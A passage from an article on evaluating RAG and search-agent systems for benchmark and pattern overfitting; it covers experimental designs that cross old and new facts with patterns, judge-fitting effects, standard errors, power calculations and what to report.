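Restarts may account for some of this. On the BrowseComp sets only, an agent that ran out of turns could clear its context and start again, up to five times. Without restarts, the gains from training were 5 to 19 points on BrowseComp and 16 to 26 on the Chinese version. The low end for BrowseComp is about the same as the gain on WideSearch, but the gains on the Chinese version are still larger.

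Deng and colleagues also tested whether longer searches explain the benefit. They trained models on 3,000 examples from other open datasets, with an average of 30, 65 or 100 searches per example. BrowseComp scores rose with the number of searches, from 55.7 to 59.7 to 60.7. Training on 3,000 of their own examples, also averaging 100 searches, produced 63.9. The number of searches therefore doesn't explain the extra 3 points, though chance might, since they ran BrowseComp only once.

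In another experiment, they removed six of the protections against shortcuts from the training questions, and the 4B model's BrowseComp score fell from 61.9 to 54.9. This is fairly good evidence that the protections make the training data more useful for BrowseComp. One of the protections is deliberately vague wording, which resembles BrowseComp's style, so the model may have learned to decode that style as well as to search better.

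The results probably reflect both a general skill and a match in form, but these experiments can't show how much each contributed. A second agent could be trained on data with the same teacher model, number of searches and hit time but a different structure, such as long comparisons. Testing both agents on both structures would show whether each does best on the structure it was trained on.

### Choosing prompts by question type

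The same before-and-after test works when developers fit a system to a benchmark through its prompts. In the Graph-RAG pipeline of Zarrinkia and colleagues, choosing between two prompts by question type scored 5.4 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA than using the better prompt alone, which is the "before" system.

To see whether the gain carries over, an evaluator would freeze both versions and give them a kind of question that neither prompt was written for, such as "Which film has a director born in London and a composer born in Leeds?" If both versions do equally well, the gain is real but limited to the original question types. If the version with two prompts does worse, it is probably sending questions to an unsuitable prompt.

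The overall gain also depends on the mix of questions. If only a fifth of users' questions resemble those in the benchmark and the rest don't benefit, a gain of 5.4 points shrinks to about 1. The developers shouldn't see the new questions before freezing the system, since they could easily add a third prompt to handle them.

### Fitting the scoring method

A system can also gain points by matching the way an evaluation scores its answers. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for RAG systems that write reports with citations. Human assessors had listed the facts each report should contain as short questions and answers, called nuggets. A language model then judged which nuggets each report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

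Dietz and colleagues built a system called Crucible, which writes its own list of likely nuggets and looks for sentences that answer them. They tested it on 19 report requests and gave it increasing knowledge of the evaluation:

- Knowing the general method seemed to help. Crucible scored 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, a similar system designed for another evaluation. The two differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.
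- Knowing the judge's prompts let Crucible discard sentences that would fail the judge's checks. Its citation score rose by 18% to 20%, although it covered fewer nuggets in most cases.
- Knowing the assessors' nuggets raised the share it covered by 44% to 59%. With the prompts as well, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures.

The last condition is an extreme case because Crucible received the exact list. But Crucible also correctly predicted some nuggets without help, which should be easier when a language model writes the official list.

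Higher scores didn't clearly mean better reports. When the researchers compared two reports on one topic, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one found the citations more trustworthy in the version that used inside knowledge. In later trials, filtering citations with the judge's prompts raised the automatic score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate task, human assessors gave different versions scores from 0.59 to 0.80. Filtering may well improve citations, but the automatic scores no longer separated good versions from mediocre ones.

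A system that has learned what the judge rewards can score too high on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. This problem is different from pattern overfitting, and held-out patterns won't reveal it because the gap between the two groups' scores stays the same. The evaluator should therefore keep the nuggets and the judge's prompts secret, and have people or a different judge score a sample of both groups.

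## Reading a drop in score

Memorized facts, worse retrieval, harder questions and pattern overfitting can all contribute to a drop in score on a new test. An evaluator can separate most of these by varying the facts, the patterns and the supplied documents independently.

### Crossing facts with patterns

The full design uses four groups of questions. The facts are either old (from the original benchmark) or new (invented, or more recent than the model's training data). The patterns are either old (used in training) or new (held out). For a system trained on chains, the groups might look like this, with *The Salt Meridian* and its director and star invented for the purpose:

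| | Old pattern | New pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts | Who is the spouse of the director of *Tenet*? | Which film has Christopher Nolan as its director and John David Washington as its star? |
| New facts | Who is the spouse of the director of *The Salt Meridian*? | Which film has Oren Vashti as its director and Callum Drewe as its star? |

Each system answers every question with no context, with the gold context and with its own retrieval, which gives 12 scores per system.

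| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| No context: old facts minus new facts | How much the model answers from memory |
| Gold context: old facts minus new facts | How much familiar facts help when the documents are supplied, plus any errors in the new documents |
| New facts: gold context minus own retrieval | What the system loses by having to find the documents |
| New facts, gold context: old patterns minus new patterns | Pattern overfitting in the reasoning, plus any difference in difficulty |
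| The same drop, minus the drop of a reference system | Pattern overfitting in the reasoning |
| The same calculation with own retrieval | Pattern overfitting in the whole system, including its searches |

The reference system should be as similar as possible to the system being tested but without the training on the old patterns, such as the same model before tuning. The last two rows can give different results. For example, a search agent that has learned to look things up in only one order might do fine with the gold context but badly with its own retrieval.

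No published study seems to have run the whole design. Gu and colleagues come closest. They tested old and new facts, all three kinds of context and six reasoning structures, but didn't hold any structure out of a system's training. Liu and colleagues ran the same half of the design with SeedRG. Liu, Lewis and colleagues compared familiar questions with new combinations, but had no gold-context condition. Kabra and colleagues compared trained and untrained models on new invented worlds and longer chains, but always supplied the evidence.

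### Calculating the excess drop

An evaluator with limited resources can test with new facts only, since memory then matters much less. Suppose two systems get these hypothetical scores when given the gold context.

| System | Old patterns | New patterns | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the old patterns | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Untuned reference | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The reference never trained on the old patterns, so its 10-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are. The tuned system dropped 8 points more, and this excess is the estimate of pattern overfitting.

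The same 8 points are also the part of the benefit of tuning that didn't carry over. Tuning added 10 points on the old patterns and 2 on the new ones. The tuned system is therefore still the better choice of the two, but users shouldn't expect a 10-point advantage on other kinds of question.

With 300 questions behind each of the four scores, the estimate is very uncertain. If the four samples are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

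SE = √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 300] ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −3 to 19 points. The result is compatible with no overfitting at all and with a serious problem.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. Extended to four scores, it becomes

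*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

where *d* is the excess drop to detect and *V* is the sum of the four products in the square root above, 0.95. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For an 8-point excess, *n* is roughly 1,160 questions per cell. Detecting an 8-point difference between the two systems on the old patterns alone would take only about 550, because that comparison involves two uncertain scores instead of four.

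### Reducing the noise

The calculation so far does not account for the fact that both systems can answer the same questions. If the same questions tend to be hard for both, much of the luck in choosing the questions affects both scores equally and cancels when we subtract one from the other. To benefit from this, the evaluator has to calculate the difference on each question and average those differences, instead of comparing two overall scores.

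Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models with similar accuracy, that is half the variance that independent samples would give. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results would halve the variance, lowering the standard error from 5.6 to 4.0 points and the requirement from 1,160 questions per cell to about 580. The old and new patterns still involve different questions, so the pairing only works within each group.

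A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this variation usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers per question makes the comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, an unpaired test can detect a difference of about 11 points between two typical models, a paired test can detect 8 points, and a paired test with averaging can detect 2 to 4 points. If half of the remaining variance in the example came from varying answers, collecting five answers per question would reduce the requirement to about 350 questions per cell. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness), because that can change the average score and increase the noise from the choice of questions.

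The uncertainty in a score is also larger than it looks when a test asks several questions about the same passage. A model tends to get those questions right or wrong together, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 unrelated questions. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

If all 1,160 new-pattern questions in a test of pattern overfitting come from three templates, the evaluator learns a lot about those three but very little about new patterns in general. It would be better to write a few questions for each of several dozen held-out templates, and to treat each template as a cluster when calculating the standard error. Likewise, a conclusion about a training method should rest on several training runs, since a single run may turn out unusually well or badly.

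### When subtraction misleads

Subtracting one system's drop from another's assumes that a given increase in difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points. This assumption often fails when the starting scores are far apart. Suppose the new patterns halve every system's chance of a correct answer. A tuned system would fall from 70% to 35% and a weak reference from 20% to 10%, so the tuned system's drop would be 25 points larger even without overfitting.

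The opposite can happen near the top of the scale. If a tuned system falls from 95% to 85% and the reference from 60% to 45%, the tuned system has lost fewer points. But its error rate has tripled, while the reference makes only about 1.4 times as many errors as before.

The tuned system in the main example kept 74% of its original score and the reference kept 83%. If the tuned system had also kept 83%, it would have scored 58% on the new patterns, so the excess drop by this measure is 6 points instead of 8. The tuned system's odds of a correct answer also fell more than the reference's, so the direction is the same on all three scales, although the size differs. An evaluator shouldn't claim to have found overfitting if the direction depends on the scale.

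SynthWorlds has a floor effect. Without documents, models score almost zero on the invented world even when the questions are easy, so the gap between the two worlds is about equal to the score on the real one. As the questions get harder, models remember fewer of the answers, so their score on the real world falls and the gap shrinks. The smaller gap doesn't mean that models rely less on memory for hard questions.

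Guessing can raise the floor for scores, especially on comparison questions. Scores without context on questions about new facts show how high that floor is for each reasoning pattern. The best remedy is to use a reference system that scores similarly on the old patterns, and a test on which neither system scores very high or very low.

### Sampling error in SeedRG's comparisons

Liu and colleagues present SeedRG as a way to reveal differences between RAG systems, but they published their scores without error bars. With GPT-5 writing the answers, HippoRAG got 35 of the 74 new HotpotQA questions right (47.3%) and GraphRAG got 27 (36.5%), a difference of eight questions.

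If we treat the scores as independent samples, the difference is 10.8 points with a standard error of 8.1. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to 27 points, so chance could explain the result. The rule of thumb for paired comparisons would lower the standard error to about 5.8 points, but the interval would still just include zero.

Both systems answered the same questions, so an exact paired test is possible in principle, counting only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if GraphRAG correctly answered at most two of the questions that HippoRAG missed, and we can't tell from the published totals whether that was the case.

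The largest gap on these questions is between HippoRAG, with 35 correct answers, and OGRAG, with 22. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.026, meaning that two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 2.6% of the time. But four systems make six pairs, and the largest of six differences will often look large by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all the pairs by default. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.15 here.

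HippoRAG beat GraphRAG on the new questions in five of six comparisons across three models and two datasets (HotpotQA and WikiHop). The two tied at 71.6% in the sixth, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HotpotQA. HippoRAG may well be the better system, but the six comparisons are far from independent because all three models answered the same 70 or 74 questions.

Liu and colleagues also generated the WikiHop questions four times and report that the scores were stable, which shows that the particular invented names didn't matter much. Every version started from the same set of original questions, so this result doesn't show what would happen with a different set.

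HippoRAG even answered three more questions correctly than GPT-5 with the gold context, which got 32 of the 74 right and was supposed to be the upper limit. That difference could easily be due to chance, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

### Ruling out other explanations

The reference system controls for difficulty only if the new questions are harder for both systems in the same way. Adding a system tuned on the new patterns provides a stronger check, but WebDetective's results don't include one.

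**Retrieval may be worse.** Liu, Lewis and colleagues found that, on Natural Questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 89.5% of questions that repeated a training question, 74.7% of questions with new combinations and 75.4% of questions with new names. Poor retrieval could therefore explain part of the drop from repeated to new questions. It can't easily explain why FiD scored 8 points lower on new combinations than on new names, since retrieval was about equally good for both.

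Zarrinkia and colleagues also made their retrieval check stricter by requiring the bridge entities as well as the answer. The share of MuSiQue questions with adequate context fell from 77% to 66%, but most errors still counted as reasoning failures in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

The gold context avoids this problem but can introduce another, because models miss documents in some positions. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed two necessary documents among 16 distractors. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly when both were among the first six documents, but 18.7% when both were among the middle six. With one in each group, it scored 21.5%, close to the worse result. Telling models which two documents to use raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when those documents came last, so some apparent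 reasoning failures were failures to find the evidence. An evaluator should shuffle the documents, use the same number of them for old and new patterns, and add a condition with no distractors.

**Faulty questions.** Human review won't catch every faulty question, but comparing against the reference system limits the effect of those it misses. If a fifth of the new questions were impossible to answer and nothing else had changed, the tuned system would fall from 70% to 56% and the reference from 60% to 48%. The excess drop would be only 2 points, even though the tuned system's raw drop would be 14.

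**Strict answer matching.** Tuning teaches a system how a benchmark phrases its answers, which may help less on new patterns. Whether a difference appears can depend on the scoring rule. On HotpotQA, a structured prompt raised the smaller of Zarrinkia and colleagues' two models from 67.0% to 70.6% when the scoring accepted equivalent answers, but exact-match accuracy stayed at 49.4%. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) scores answers both by exact match and by a softer rule, which treats different forms of the same number as equal and accepts answers whose words largely overlap with the reference. If the excess drop disappears under the softer rule, phrasing probably caused it.

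**Refusals.** Most scoring counts "I don't know" as an error. With the ordinary prompt, the same small model declined to answer 12% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of MuSiQue questions. Its accuracy was 67% on HotpotQA and 24% on MuSiQue, a gap of 43 points, but the gap was about 27 points among the questions it answered. Neither figure is the true difference in ability, since a cautious model skips the questions it finds hardest. The evaluator should report refusals separately and repeat the test with an instruction to give a best guess.

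Formatting errors can have a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues switched two open models from one round of retrieval to a method that alternates searching with reasoning, the smaller model's score on the real-world questions fell from 41 to 31. They attribute the drop to the model's trouble following the prompt's format.

### Checking the test itself

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of change in models, but describes several checks that would suit a test for pattern overfitting. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the evaluator applies the whole calculation to two runs of the reference system, the excess drop should be close to zero. If it often isn't, the error bars are too small. The paper cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations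 are 40% to 60% too small, so the true uncertainty may be around twice the reported figure.

Another check is a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. The evaluator could train a small model on a single template until it does badly on everything else, then see whether the test detects the overfitting.

A third is to decide in advance the largest excess drop that would count as negligible, because a non-significant result is often mistaken for evidence that a system doesn't overfit. If the limit is 3 points, the whole confidence interval has to lie between −3 and 3. In the example, that would take more than 2,000 questions per cell, even with paired questions.

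### What to report

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the standard errors, and the paired differences and correlations between models. For a test of pattern overfitting, a reader also needs to know:

- which patterns counted as old and new, how finely the evaluator distinguished them, and how much of the training data the evaluator could search for the new ones
- how the tuned and reference systems differ, and how many training runs each result covers
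- the score in every cell, including those without context, with the number of questions and templates behind it
- the excess drop with its confidence interval, and whether its direction holds when measured as a share of the original score
- the results under a strict and a softer scoring rule, with refusals and formatting errors listed separately for each pattern
- how many faulty questions reviewers found in each group
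- what the evaluator decided before seeing the scores, including the smallest drop that would matter and the number of comparisons planned

The evaluator should also release each system's result on every question, so that readers can run the paired test that SeedRG's published totals don't allow.
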